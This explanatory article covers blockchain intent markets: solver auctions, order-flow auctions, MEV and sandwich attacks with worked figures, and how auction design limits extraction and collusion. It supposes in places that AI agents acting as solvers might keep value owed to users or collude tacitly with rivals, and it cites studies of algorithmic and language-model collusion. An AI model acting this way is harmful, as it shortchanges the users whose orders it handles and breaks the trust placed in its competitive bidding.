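# When Autonomous Agents Compete to Fulfil User Intents: What Prevents Extraction and Collusion

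## What intents, solvers and order flow are

An intent is a signed statement of the result a user wants and the limits on what they will accept, leaving the method to others. The most common kind is an order to trade, such as selling a token for at least a set amount by a set time. Firms called solvers (fillers or resolvers on some venues) bid to carry out the order, and the firm that offers the user the most usually wins. These markets developed on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain and anyone can read. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni et al., 2024) traces the idea to Anoma, a blockchain project that sought a reliable way to carry out transactions across several ledgers.

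Most solvers today run conventional trading software, but AI agents already trade for some people, and the same kind of agent could write a user's intents or bid to fulfil other people's. Whether the solver is an AI agent or conventional software, the user lets it choose how to fulfil the intent and relies on competition between solvers to get a good result. A solver may keep value the user could have had, or the solvers may stop competing.

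### Instructions and intents

Someone who trades directly on a blockchain exchange such as Uniswap signs a transaction that fixes every step, including which program to call, which operation to run and what amounts to use. *Intents*, a documentation page from the solver venue CoW Protocol, describes such a path as "set in stone". The trader gets whatever price that route yields at execution, within a tolerance. An intent only lists constraints, much like giving a taxi driver an address and a maximum fare instead of dictating every turn. A computer can't execute it directly, so somebody has to find transactions that satisfy the constraints.

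Intents closely resemble the request for quote, which finance used long before blockchains. In a request for quote, a customer asks several dealers for a price at once and takes the best one. Aldridge's (2026) survey of how trading rules have changed, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, classes intents as the blockchain version of this. Chitra and colleagues see one real addition in intents, that users can attach almost any kind of condition. Their example is an order to move a token to another blockchain only if its price has varied by less than some threshold on a list of exchanges.

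### One order, from request to settlement

For example, a person might want to sell 20 tokens that trade at $2,500 each on large outside exchanges, or $50,000 in all. The outside price is the reference price, and anyone can check the result against it. The seller wants dollars (in practice, a token that its issuer redeems for a dollar) and will accept no less than $49,500. This minimum is the limit price, and anything the seller receives above it is the surplus. One basis point (a hundredth of one per cent) of this order is worth $5.

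The seller can type these numbers into a form or tell an AI agent to sell the tokens today. The user's agent is an AI agent that turns such a request into an intent and acts for the person. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents and blockchains work together, models this step as a function from ordinary language to a set of constraints, each a true-or-false test of the ledger after the trade. Here the tests would be that no more than 20 tokens left the account, at least $49,500 arrived, and both happened before the deadline. Solvers are free to ignore any preference of the seller's that the agent didn't turn into a test, such as waiting when the market is falling.

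The signed intent now goes to auction. On CoW Protocol, it joins a batch with other people's orders, and when the batch closes, solvers compute ways to settle it. A solver can sell the tokens to public pools, which are stocks of tokens that a program trades at prices set by a formula. It can also fill the order from its own inventory or a private dealer's, or match the seller directly with someone who wants those tokens, which avoids the pool's fee. Suppose three solvers bid, and after their costs solver A can deliver $49,950, solver B $49,900 and solver C $49,700.

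The winner then submits a transaction for settlement. CoW Protocol's *Solvers* explains that the settlement contract, a program on the ledger, checks the seller's signature, the quantity and the limit price. The trade goes through only if all three checks pass.

The contract can establish that the seller received at least $49,500, but not that the seller received the most anyone could have delivered, since that would require knowing every price on every outside venue, including private ones. Chitra and colleagues contrast this with the price-variation condition above, which the computers that keep the ledger can verify afterwards. The code therefore protects only the first $49,500 of the order, and the seller has to rely on competition, backed by any rules and penalties, for the few hundred dollars above that.

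Chitra and colleagues treat the user as a principal who employs a better-informed agent, the solver. They use "agent" in the economic sense of a party hired to act for another, so a solver need not involve AI. An agent-solver is a solver that uses an AI agent to choose its bids.

The order is also valuable as information, because anyone who sees it before it settles knows that $50,000 worth of tokens is about to come up for sale and may be able to trade ahead of it. (Profit from choosing, ordering or inserting transactions around other people's is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.) The stream of such orders is called order flow, and it is valuable to whoever sees or handles it first. American stockbrokers have long had private arrangements for order flow. Chitra and colleagues quote the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as finding that brokers send more than 90 per cent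 of individual investors' marketable orders to six dealers. In December 2022 the SEC proposed that some of these orders should go to auction first, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, as Aldridge records. An order-flow auction sells the right to trade on users' orders and returns some of the proceeds to the users.

### Auction formats

In an open auction, solvers see one another's bids and can improve on them. B stops bidding at $49,900, and A wins by offering slightly more. In a sealed auction, nobody sees a rival's bid before the deadline. CoW DAO (2026), the organisation behind CoW Protocol, reported in its April recap that it had just started hiding solvers' bids until the deadline, reasoning that solvers who cannot see each other's bids will choose their strategies independently.

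A sealed auction also needs a rule for what the winner must deliver. Under the second-price rule, the best bidder wins but delivers only what the runner-up offered. Solver A can safely bid its full $49,950 and will deliver the runner-up's $49,900. Its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it delivers, so it gains nothing by bidding low. Under the first-price rule, the winner delivers what it bid. A solver that bids everything it can deliver then earns nothing, so it offers less than it could, which is called shading the bid.

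In a Dutch auction, the payout that the order demands starts higher than any solver could deliver and falls over time until one of them accepts. A solver that waits makes more if it wins but is more likely to lose. Bidders in a sealed first-price auction face the same trade-off, and in auction theory the two formats are strategically equivalent.

How far a solver shades depends on how many rivals it expects. Chitra and colleagues use the standard formula. Let p be what the solver can deliver, k the number of bidders, and F(x) the chance that any one rival can deliver no more than x. Then

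bid = p − [∫ F(x)^(k−1) dx] ÷ F(p)^(k−1),

where the integral runs from the floor (the price the user could get anyway) up to p. If what solvers can deliver is spread evenly between $49,500 and $50,000, and the limit price serves as the floor, the formula reduces to a simple rule: offer the fraction (k − 1)/k of the gain above the floor. Solver A can deliver $450 above it. With one rival A offers half of that, for a bid of $49,725. With nine rivals it offers nine tenths and bids $49,905. The seller is $180 better off in the second case, though nobody in the first case did anything wrong.

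Counting solvers overstates competition when one of them does most of the business. The Herfindahl index (HHI) accounts for this by summing the squares of their market shares. Three solvers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have an index of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Five equal solvers have an index of 0.20, and a single solver has an index of 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, so the three unequal solvers are about as concentrated as 2.6 equal ones. A high index means that fewer firms would have to cooperate to hold bids down, but it does not prove misconduct, since the leading firms may simply be better at the work.

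### Extraction and collusion on the same order

Extraction means taking value from an order when the user could have received that value under honest competition. Suppose the venue runs an open or second-price auction, so that honest bidding gives the seller $49,900. A keeps the remaining $50, which it earned by finding a better route. This is not extraction, because no rival would have paid the seller more.

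Now suppose A wins at $49,900 but delivers only $49,600. Without anyone's help, A has kept another $300 that the auction had assigned to the seller. The trade is still $100 above the limit price, so a contract that checks only the limit accepts it.

Collusion requires at least two solvers. Suppose B agrees to stay out of this auction if A stays out of the next one. A's best remaining rival is then C, so A wins at $49,700 and the seller loses $200. A still delivers everything it bid, and so does B when it wins the next auction. If C also joined, the winning bid could drop to the limit price, and the seller would lose the whole surplus.

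| What happens | Winning bid | Seller receives | Loss against honest bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bidding | $49,900 | $49,900 | none |
| A delivers less than it bid | $49,900 | $49,600 | $300 |
| A and B collude, C does not | $49,700 | $49,700 | $200 |
| All three collude | $49,500 | $49,500 | $400 |

Both practices cost the seller money. Anyone who compares A's bid with its payment can detect the short delivery from a single order. The agreement between A and B breaks no promise on any order, so an observer would have to notice over many auctions that the two seldom bid hard against each other. In the collusion case, one independent solver saved the seller $200, even though it was not a very good one.

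A and B here form a bidding ring, a group of bidders who gain by bidding less aggressively than they would as rivals. They made a deal, but bidders can also collude tacitly, without one, when each holds back only because it expects the other to punish an aggressive bid with a price war. A cartel-like outcome is a weaker notion, which requires only that prices or profits are near the monopoly level, whether or not anyone enforces them.

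### How much trade goes through solvers and AI agents

In its April recap, CoW DAO reported $4.0 billion in volume for the month, from 292,947 trades and 47,700 active wallets. The average trade was about $13,700, so the $50,000 order is large for the venue but not unusual. Cumulative volume passed $200 billion in the same month, five years after launch. Of April's volume, $3.8 billion was on the Ethereum blockchain. In November, according to NewsBTC's *CoW Swap Adds Native Solana Trading With Solver Auctions* (2026), the protocol's trading site opened an early version on Solana, another large blockchain.

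Intent-based trading is still a small part of blockchain trading. All decentralised exchanges together handled $52.42 billion in one week of November, according to the DefiLlama figures in EconoTimes' *Decentralized-Exchange Volume Rises 18.59% to $52.42 Billion* (2026). At that rate, they would handle CoW's entire April volume in about half a day. CoW is only one of several solver venues, so this comparison understates the size of intent-based trading.

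AI agents that trade for people are newer. The brokerage Robinhood launched agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in September 2026, and by the end of that month more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them, according to the company (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). That is about half a per cent of its roughly 29 million users. The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have similar features. On blockchains themselves, Xia and colleagues count more than 4,000 deployed agents on Olas, which they consider the most technically mature agent platform. These counts of accounts and programs don't show how much money the agents move, or whether any of it passes through a solver auction.

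Aldridge lists open standards that let an agent use outside tools, pay without a human present and prove its identity, but finds none for deciding who gets a scarce resource when many agents want it. Auctions are an obvious candidate for making that decision.

### Two bodies of evidence

Evidence on solver markets comes from real orders with money at stake, but the bidders are trading firms. CoW Protocol describes solvers as optimisation algorithms and estimates that an advanced team can earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Some of these firms very likely use machine learning. Liz Martin, head of Coinbase Institutional, told Ang that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". But a model that predicts a token's price is very different from a language model that decides how to bid against rivals.

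Evidence on collusion among language models comes mostly from simulated markets, though there is field evidence for simpler pricing software. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in two-station markets rose once both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Simulations with language models are hard to interpret. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model traders settle on the competitive price less reliably than markets of people do, so a high price among such traders may reflect poor trading rather than collusion.

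Little research covers both intents and AI agents. In May 2026 Xia and colleagues wrote that no work had analysed what happens when AI agents both create and solve intents. Several papers have since studied closely related problems. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) had self-interested language-model agents bid for successive steps of a task under first-price, second-price and one other auction rule. Markets without competition failed, but imperfect competition left the agents enough profit to survive while tasks still succeeded at low cost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) considers a user whose task any of many AI agents could perform, and finds in simulation that first-price auctions often waste much less value than the theoretical worst case.

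The closest work in form, *Diagon* (2026), slightly predates the survey. It simulates a labour market in which every language-model agent both posts tasks and submits sealed bids to do other agents' tasks. But the agents trade cognitive work, and the agent that posted a task judges the result and sets the final payment, with half the winning bid guaranteed. The price in a token sale, by contrast, can be checked on the ledger. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes how a user's agent could draw up a swap intent, collect quotes from solvers and review the execution, within spending caps and a list of approved assets. It does not analyse how agent-solvers would bid for that order.

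As of early December 2026, the gap that Xia and colleagues described still seems open. Any forecast about agent-solvers has to rely on evidence about trading firms in real auctions and language models in artificial ones, neither of which is a close match.

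## How value is taken from an order, and auctions that return it

After a trader signs a trade on Ethereum, it goes by default to a public waiting area, the mempool, where anyone can read its size, direction and limit price before it executes. Firms called block builders pick transactions from the mempool and from private sources, put them in order, and bid to have their block added to the chain. A validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, accepts the best bid about every twelve seconds. Searchers, traders looking for maximal extractable value (MEV), pay builders to place their own transactions just before or after other people's. Some of their earnings come out of the user's payout.

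### A sandwich attack in numbers

In a sandwich attack, a searcher trades ahead of the user in the same direction, lets the user trade at the worse price, and then reverses its own trade.

Suppose the seller from the previous section skips the solvers and sells the 20 tokens directly to a public pool. A constant-product pool holds x tokens and y dollars and accepts any trade that keeps x·y equal to a constant k. This one holds 4,000 tokens and $10 million, so its price matches the outside price of $2,500 and k is 40 billion. Ignoring the pool's fee for now, a sale without interference raises x to 4,020, so y must fall to 40 billion ÷ 4,020, or $9,950,249. The seller receives the difference, $49,751. The limit price is still $49,500, about half a per cent lower, and traders call this gap the slippage tolerance.

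Now a searcher sees the order and sells 10 tokens first. The table rounds to the nearest dollar.

| Step | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | $10,000,000 | |
| Attacker sells 10 tokens | 4,010 | $9,975,062 | attacker receives $24,938 |
| User sells 20 tokens | 4,030 | $9,925,558 | user receives $49,504 |
| Attacker buys 10 tokens | 4,020 | $9,950,249 | attacker pays $24,690 |

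The attacker ends with its original tokens plus about $247, and the user receives $247 less than without the attack. The amounts match because the pool ends up exactly where the user's trade alone would have left it.

The attacker couldn't have taken much more. If it had sold 11 tokens first, the user's payout would have dropped to $49,479, below the limit, and the trade would have failed. The loss cannot exceed the gap between the undisturbed payout and the limit, which is $251 here. A limit of $49,700 would have capped the loss at $51. But even without an attack, prices move between signing and execution, so a tighter limit makes the trade more likely to fail.

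The attacker would pay a pool fee of 0.3 per cent on each of its two trades, about $150 in total, leaving it roughly $100. It also has to outbid every other searcher who has seen the same order.

### How much MEV searchers take on Ethereum

*Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.2 million MEV transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, worth a total of $168.5 million. This total includes both the searchers' profits and their payments to block producers.

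| Type | Transactions | Value | Average share paid to block producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | 890,967 | $66.5 million | 95% |
| Arbitrage between pools | 915,194 | $52.6 million | 67% |
| Back-runs | 405,701 | $28.2 million | 76% |
| Liquidations | 4,759 | $21.2 million | 68% |

Arbitrage here means buying in one pool and selling in another without targeting anyone's order. A back-run follows a particular order and profits from the price gap that order leaves. A liquidation closes a loan whose collateral has lost too much value. Of the four, only the sandwich makes the user's trade worse.

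Most of these opportunities are tiny. The median is worth $3 and the mean $76, and the top one per cent account for 68 per cent of the value. The 95 per cent figure for sandwiches reflects fierce competition among searchers to attack the same orders. This competition does nothing for the victims, because it only moves the money from searchers to whoever controls the ordering of the block.

That control is concentrated in two builders, which now produce nearly 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks, according to Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*. They count more than one sandwich for every two blocks, while Adadurov and colleagues' total, from a different data provider, works out at about one for every three. Mizrach and Yoshida also estimate that users would together pay nearly $7.2 million a month for a guarantee of staying in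 the first quarter of the block.

### Attacks on orders sent privately

The obvious defence is to keep the order out of the mempool by sending it to builders through a private channel, which usually requires the user to change one wallet setting. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023) found that only 3 of 8,294 private swaps involving the dollar token USDC lost more than $5 to adverse price movement. It also warned that the trust these channels rely on might not last.

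Many victims move to private channels. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) found in *Sandwiched and Silent* that 37 per cent of users had tried private routing within 60 days of their first sandwich, rising to 54 per cent by the seventh. Users who switched had lost about as much per attack as those who didn't. The private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from about 32 per cent in November 2024 to 50 per cent in February 2025.

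Mancino and Rezzoli also found 2,932 sandwiches against private orders in November and December 2024, with losses of $409,237, compared with 117,581 sandwiches against public orders. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports substantially fewer private attacks, partly because outages in a mempool archive had made some public orders look private. It identifies 30,607 on Ethereum over the three years to June 2026, with a gross profit of $622,358, or about $20 each. This total profit is less than one per cent of what all sandwiches took in a single year, according to Adadurov and colleagues' figures. Private routing on Ethereum still removes most of the risk of being sandwiched.

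The problem is much worse on Solana, even though it has no public mempool and each order goes only to the few validators due to produce the next blocks. Heimbach and colleagues find 28.0 million sandwiches on Solana, with a gross profit of $383.4 million. Half of the early attacks landed in blocks from validators with a disproportionate number of attacks. That share fell to 2 per cent after large stake pools withdrew their backing from suspect validators, but attackers still carried out about 20,000 sandwiches a day. The victims now cluster among users of a few trading apps. Axiom alone has accounted for more than 37 per cent of victims since the spring of 2025, although 98.5 per cent of its victims' transactions carried a flag meant to stop front-running. It is unclear from the data whether these apps leak orders or handle trades that are easier to attack.

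On Base, another blockchain, three wallets ran a script that sold similar amounts about every two minutes. A bot predicted the sales and placed its trades around them more than 230 times, without needing to see the orders. Software that trades on a fixed schedule is exposed to this attack even if it hides each order.

### How an order-flow auction works

Some MEV doesn't hurt the user. After the undisturbed sale of 20 tokens, the pool's price is about $2,475, while the tokens still sell for $2,500 elsewhere. A searcher can buy 20 tokens from the pool for $49,751 and sell them elsewhere for $50,000. This back-run earns $249 before fees and doesn't change the seller's payout. Because the seller's order created this opportunity, an order-flow auction gives the seller most of what searchers bid for it.

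MEV-Share, run by the research and infrastructure firm Flashbots, is one of the main examples. The Block's *Flashbots rolls out MEV-Share to distribute profits with Ethereum users* (2023) dates its beta version to April 2023. It works like this:

1. The wallet sends the signed order to Flashbots instead of the mempool.
2. Flashbots shows searchers hints about the order. By default these are an identifier and a partial log of what the trade does, and the user can reveal more or less.
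3. Searchers design back-runs and attach bids. Flashbots rejects any bundle of transactions that puts a trade ahead of the user's.
4. A builder places the order and the winning back-run in a block and pays the refund.

According to *Combined refunds*, a post on Flashbots' forum, builders calculate the refund from a field in the bundle that gives the percentage of the searcher's payment to return. By current default, Flashbots sends 90 per cent to the user and 10 per cent to the validator. If the winning searcher bids $190 of its $249, the seller gets $171, the validator gets $19, and the searcher keeps $59.

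The seller gets 90 per cent of the bid, not of the back-run's value. A searcher with no rivals might bid $10, and the seller would get $9. In Adadurov and colleagues' data, back-running searchers paid out 76 per cent of the value on average, so the $190 is realistic.

MEV Blocker, which CoW DAO used to co-own, shows searchers most of each transaction but removes the user's signature and slippage tolerance. It also mixes real orders with fake ones, so a searcher that tries to front-run may trade ahead of an order that doesn't exist. MEV Blocker discards the bundles built on fakes, reattaches the signatures to the rest, and picks the bundle with the highest refund to the user, even if another would pay the validator more. Users get 90 per cent here too. Builders pay for access to the orders, and MEV Blocker passes half of these fees to the wallets that supply the orders.

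Actual refunds are often zero. In *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, Vinyas and Janicot (2025) sent identical transactions through four services in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 120 swaps they compared, 43 traded ether against a dollar token. None of those 43 produced a back-run, because the pools were too deep for one ordinary trade to move the price much. Over all the swaps, MEV Blocker's refund averaged 0.0035 ether, or around $12 at the time. Flashbots' averaged either 0.00088 or 0.0016 ether (the study gives both figures), and the other two services, Blink and Merkle, refunded nothing. The ranking is weak evidence, because Vinyas and Janicot worked for CoW DAO when it still co-owned MEV Blocker, and only about 30 swaps in each comparison produced any back-run.

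### How orders leaked from the auctions

Of the private orders that attackers tried to sandwich on Ethereum, 62.7 per cent appear in the records of at least one order-flow auction. Heimbach and colleagues attribute all seven of the bots involved to a single operator, since their code is similar and they mostly took over from one another within a week. They found no builder whose blocks held an unusual number of the attacks, so they looked at the auctions instead. (One of the authors works at Flashbots.)

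They identify a plausible leak between MEV-Share and MEV Blocker. Each transaction has a hash, a short code computed from its contents. MEV Blocker reveals the hashes of both real and fake orders, while MEV-Share protects users by publishing only a hash of each hash. A searcher who follows both services can hash MEV Blocker's hashes again and look for matches in MEV-Share's list. A match shows that the order is real, so MEV Blocker's fake orders no longer protect it. Among victims that any auction had handled, 28.3 per cent appear in both services.

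Searchers approved by Blink need no such trick, because Blink shows them the full transaction. Blink handled 62.2 per cent of the same victims. This shows that approved searchers had everything they needed to carry out the attacks, but doesn't prove that any of them did.

Wallets and apps may send the same order to several services to get faster execution or better refunds, and users have little control over this. Combining services can be unsafe even when each one is safe on its own.

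A competing back-run can also make a sandwich attack unprofitable. If an arbitrageur restores the pool's price to $2,500 right after the user's trade, the attacker must pay at least $25,000 to buy back the 10 tokens it sold for $24,938. But the arbitrageur needs somewhere else to trade the token, and for 68 per cent of the victims, the attacked pool was the only active one for that pair. Auctioning these orders often exposes the user with little chance of a refund, and Heimbach and colleagues suggest that services should withhold them from searchers.

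### Open against sealed bids

According to *Refund rule*, another post on Flashbots' forum, searchers usually compete in a sealed first-price auction, while builders compete for the block in a more open auction where they can respond to each other's bids. Adadurov and colleagues ask whether a different format would raise more money.

In theory the format doesn't matter if the bidders are alike and value the opportunity independently. But searchers all watch the same pools and prices, so an opportunity that is valuable to one is probably valuable to the others. Adadurov and colleagues model searcher i's valuation as

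v_i = exp(μ + σ(√ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·ε_i)),

where Z is a random factor common to all searchers, ε_i is specific to searcher i, and ρ sets how closely their values move together. They fitted μ and σ to the 2.2 million transactions and simulated a million auctions for each combination of ρ and number of bidders. With ρ = 0, the formats raised the same amount to within 0.2 per cent. With ρ = 0.5, they didn't:

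| Bidders | Open ascending or sealed second-price | Dutch or sealed first-price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15.24 | $11.93 | 28% |
| 5 | $59.87 | $51.10 | 17% |
| 10 | $128.21 | $112.48 | 14% |

When bidders' values are correlated, the runner-up's value is closer to the winner's, so the winner pays more in open ascending and second-price auctions. Bidders in first-price auctions respond to correlation by bidding closer to their values, but they still bid below them. The study's title is therefore a little misleading, because the important factor is whether bidders gain by bidding below their values, and they don't in a sealed second-price auction.

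Applied to what searchers paid over the year, the gap is between $10 million and $17.4 million. Adadurov and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes that bidders are identical and that switching auction formats costs nothing. They also assume the values of ρ rather than estimating them. The extra money would go to the auctioneer, so users would gain only if a refund rule passed it on to them.

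Collusion can reverse the recommendation. Open auctions make it easier for bidders to coordinate because they can see when their rivals drop out. Adadurov and colleagues therefore prefer first-price or Dutch auctions when the same few searchers meet repeatedly, as the sandwich bots do. CoW Protocol hid its solvers' bids in April for a similar reason.

### Sharing the reward among searchers

In a first-price auction, a searcher that loses, even narrowly, earns nothing. Sarenche and Liu (2026), in *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, argue that this concentrates the market. They cite an earlier count in which eleven searchers did more than 80 per cent of the arbitrage between blockchain pools and centralised exchanges, and two of them did almost half. In their model, searchers differ in how often they spot an opportunity and how much value they can get from it. If m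 searchers can always get more value than the rest and nearly always spot the opportunity, the effective number of searchers earning rewards (1 divided by the Herfindahl index of their rewards) approaches m, no matter how many others compete.

Their alternative uses the Shapley value, which pays each participant its average contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. Suppose searcher A can extract $100 from an opportunity and searcher B can extract $90, but neither can extract anything without the validator. A adds $100 if only the validator has joined before it, $10 if both the validator and B have, and nothing if the validator has not. Averaged over the six possible orders, A gets $20, B gets $15 and the validator gets $65. A first-price auction would have given B nothing, although B's presence forces A to bid high.

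Paying runners-up gives searchers a reason to submit fake bids. If B submits a copy of its bid under another name, the same calculation still gives B $15 in total, but A's reward falls to $12.50 and the validator's rises to $72.50. B and the validator could agree to split the extra $7.50. Sarenche and Liu therefore limit how many submissions can share the reward. Above the limit, their mechanism switches to a more conservative rule and destroys whatever is left over. They prove that with suitable settings a searcher can't expect to gain from such copies, alone or together with the validator. In their numerical tests, the design helps most where first-price rewards go to only a few searchers.

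The user whose order created the opportunity gets nothing from this split. *Shapley Value-Based Approach for Redistributing Revenue of Matchmaking of Private Transactions* (Rasheed, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to users. In its example, one searcher wants trades 1 and 2, another wants 3 and 4, and a third wants 2 and 4. Trades 2 and 4 each earn 34.6 per cent of the revenue, and trades 1 and 3 each earn 15.4 per cent. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of trades grows, so the paper estimates the shares by random sampling.

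### Why a better fee rule isn't enough

Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024) proved in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World* that when block producers take MEV themselves, no fee rule, apart from trivial cases, can make honest bidding best for users and also make following the rule best for the producer. This rules out the simpler approach of designing transaction fees so that producers have no reason to deviate.

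Suppose a block has room for one more trade. Order A offers a $3 fee and would let the producer make $200 from a sandwich, while order B offers a $50 fee and no MEV. If the rule requires including B, the producer gains by breaking it. If the rule lets the producer choose whichever order earns it more, A's owner has no reason to offer even $3, since the MEV will get the order included anyway.

They get around this by adding searchers, whose bids reveal how much MEV each order carries. In their design, users, searchers and the producer all do best by behaving honestly. It achieves roughly half of the greatest possible total benefit when trades are small compared with the block. They also show that no deterministic design that keeps bidding honest and resists fake identities can guarantee more than half. This is a good theoretical argument for order-flow auctions, but someone has to run the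 auction.

### Can bidders trust the auctioneer?

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder would notice. A sealed second-price auction isn't credible. If searcher A bids $240 and the best rival bids $190, A should pay $190, but the auctioneer can invent a rival bid of $239 and A can't tell. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing another. They proved that a revenue-maximising auction can have at most two of three properties: it is credible, honest bidding is the best strategy, and sealed bids are taken in a single round. The first-price auction lacks the second property, and the open ascending auction lacks the third.

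This weakens the case for second-price auctions among searchers. Adadurov and colleagues recommend them only where bidders can verify the process, for instance through a program on the ledger.

Credibility in this sense assumes that the auctioneer only wants revenue. An operator with an affiliated searcher could read the sealed bid of $190 and have the affiliate bid $191. The user would gain a little on that order, but over time other searchers would find that they win only when the affiliate doesn't want the trade, and they would stop investing in good bids.

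Operators have interests of this kind. Vinyas and Janicot reported in early 2025 that Flashbots sent private orders to its own builder before any other, and that Blink and Merkle chose their searchers by undisclosed criteria. Blink and Merkle kept the whole back-run payment unless the sender had registered for refunds. According to *Combined refunds*, services like these also began in 2024 to use the refund field to return part of the user's own priority fee to the wallet or app that supplied the order.

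Secure hardware offers some protection. In its faster mode, Flashbots gives searchers the full transaction without the signature, but only inside hardware designed to stop them from taking the information out.

### Payment for order flow

Stockbrokers have a similar conflict of interest. Dealers pay American brokers for customers' orders, and the broker decides which dealer gets them. The customer usually receives a price at least as good as the best public quote, but the broker keeps the payment. In December 2020 Robinhood paid $65 million to settle charges by the SEC, which found that worse prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34.1 million, even after subtracting what they saved on commissions. The European Union has since banned these payments to brokers, and the last national exemptions ended in June 2026.

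Payment for order flow may not be the main problem. In *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed identical stock orders with several brokers and found that the average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 per cent. The payments didn't explain the differences, which arose because dealers gave customers of some brokers better prices than customers of others.

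Order-flow auctions improve on this arrangement by sending most of the bid to the user, and anyone can check the refund on the ledger. But the half of builder fees that MEV Blocker gives to wallets is also a payment for order flow, and a wallet may choose its route for that payment rather than for the user's refund. Most wallet users lack the protections that a stockbroker's clients have, which are the broker's legal duty to seek the best execution and a public quote to measure it against. To find out whether their wallet picked the best route, they would have to send the same trade through every service, as Vinyas and Janicot did.

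## How a solver auction sets the price a user gets

The auctions in the previous section give users part of what searchers earn from their orders. A solver auction comes earlier and sets the price of the trade itself. CoW Protocol is the largest of the three main venues on Ethereum. It handled $11.2 billion there in September 2025, compared with $1.8 billion for 1inch Fusion and $650 million for UniswapX. These figures come from the 2025 revision of Canidio and Henneke's *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (2024). Canidio and Henneke both work for CoW Protocol and helped design its current auction.

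### From bids to winners on CoW Protocol

Until mid-2025, a single solver won each whole batch of orders, even if a rival had a better price for one of them. Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues (2025), in *CIP-67*, proposed replacing this with a "fair combinatorial auction", and CoW's token holders approved it that May. It works like this:

1. Solvers submit as many bids as they like. A single bid covers one directed pair, meaning all the orders in the batch that sell the same token for the same other token. A group bid covers several pairs. Within a bid, every order on the same directed pair gets the same price.
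2. For each pair, the protocol finds the best single bid, which becomes the reference outcome.
3. The protocol rejects every group bid that gives any pair less than its reference outcome.
4. From the remaining bids, the protocol takes the one with the highest score, removes all bids that overlap with it, and repeats until none are left.
5. Each winner submits its trades to the ledger before a deadline.

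CoW Protocol's *What is solving?* defines a bid's score as the surplus it gives users plus the fees it pays the protocol, all converted into one currency. Because the score includes fees, a solver can't win just because its orders carry lower ones.

Group bids exist because some orders are cheaper to carry out together. For example, if the batch holds the order to sell 20 tokens and another user's order to buy some of the same token, a solver can match the two directly. The table leaves out protocol fees.

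| Bid | Surplus for the seller | Surplus for the buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A, seller's order only | $10 | | $10 |
| Solver B, buyer's order only | | $12 | $12 |
| Solver C, both orders | $12 | $15 | $27 |
| Solver D, both orders | $21 | $11 | $32 |

D creates the most value, but the protocol rejects its bid because the buyer would get $1 less than from B alone. C's bid passes, and both users do better than they would have separately. The protocol therefore accepts $27 of value instead of $32, even though the seller could compensate the buyer under D's bid and still come out ahead. That compensation is complicated by the seller receiving dollars and the buyer receiving tokens. Canidio and Henneke point out that the auctioneer doesn't know how much each trader values the other's asset, and that converting one into the other costs money.

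Canidio and Henneke study this trade-off in a model with two traders and two solvers, each better at filling one of the two orders. In separate auctions, a solver can win the order it is better at while returning little to the trader, because its only rival is weak there. A single-winner batch auction makes the solvers compete for both orders together, but the gains may go mostly to one trader. Under the fair combinatorial auction, with first-price bids on single orders, each trader gets more than in separate first-price auctions, partly because a solver can get its rival's group bid excluded by bidding high on a single order. But a solver that expects to exclude its rival's group bid faces less competition for the group and can bid less for it, so the traders' combined payout is never higher than in the batch auction and is sometimes lower.

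### How well the selection rule works

Finding the best combination of bids takes too much computation to be practical when there are many orders, so step 4 uses a shortcut. Before switching to the new auction, CoW tested the shortcut by replaying about 35,500 auctions from February and March 2025. A forum post also titled *CIP-67* gives the results. The new auction raised the total score by 1.2 per cent, and the share of orders that went through the first time a solver proposed a solution rose from 69 to 92 per cent. Replacing the shortcut with a full search made almost no difference.

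The replay relied on guesses about which group bids solvers would make, and it ignored failed settlements. In a much smaller test with invented bids from 15 solvers on seven orders, the shortcut captured 27 per cent less value than a longer search. The shortcut is adequate for small batches, but it could lose significant value if batches grow.

Larger batches also give solvers more scope to manipulate the filter, which is meant to stop a group bid from giving a user less than a single bid would. The forum post *Combinatorial Auctions* works through a case with three orders and three solvers. Under honest bidding, solver 3 wins the first order with a single bid of $11 and earns a reward of $2. The filter rejects another solver's group bid because it would give that order only $10. If solver 3 lowers its own bid to $10, the group bid passes the filter and wins. Solver 3 still wins a different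 order, and its reward rises to $7 because rewards depend on the total score, which rises from $41 to $46. The user who placed the first order gets $10 instead of $11.

The trick needs at least three orders in a batch, and about 85 per cent of batches had two or fewer when the post was published. Solver 3 would also have to guess its rivals' bids.

### What the winner earns

The winner must deliver the full amount it bid, and the protocol pays it a separate reward. CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* gives the formula:

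reward = T − R − M, but no more than the upper cap and no less than minus the lower cap.

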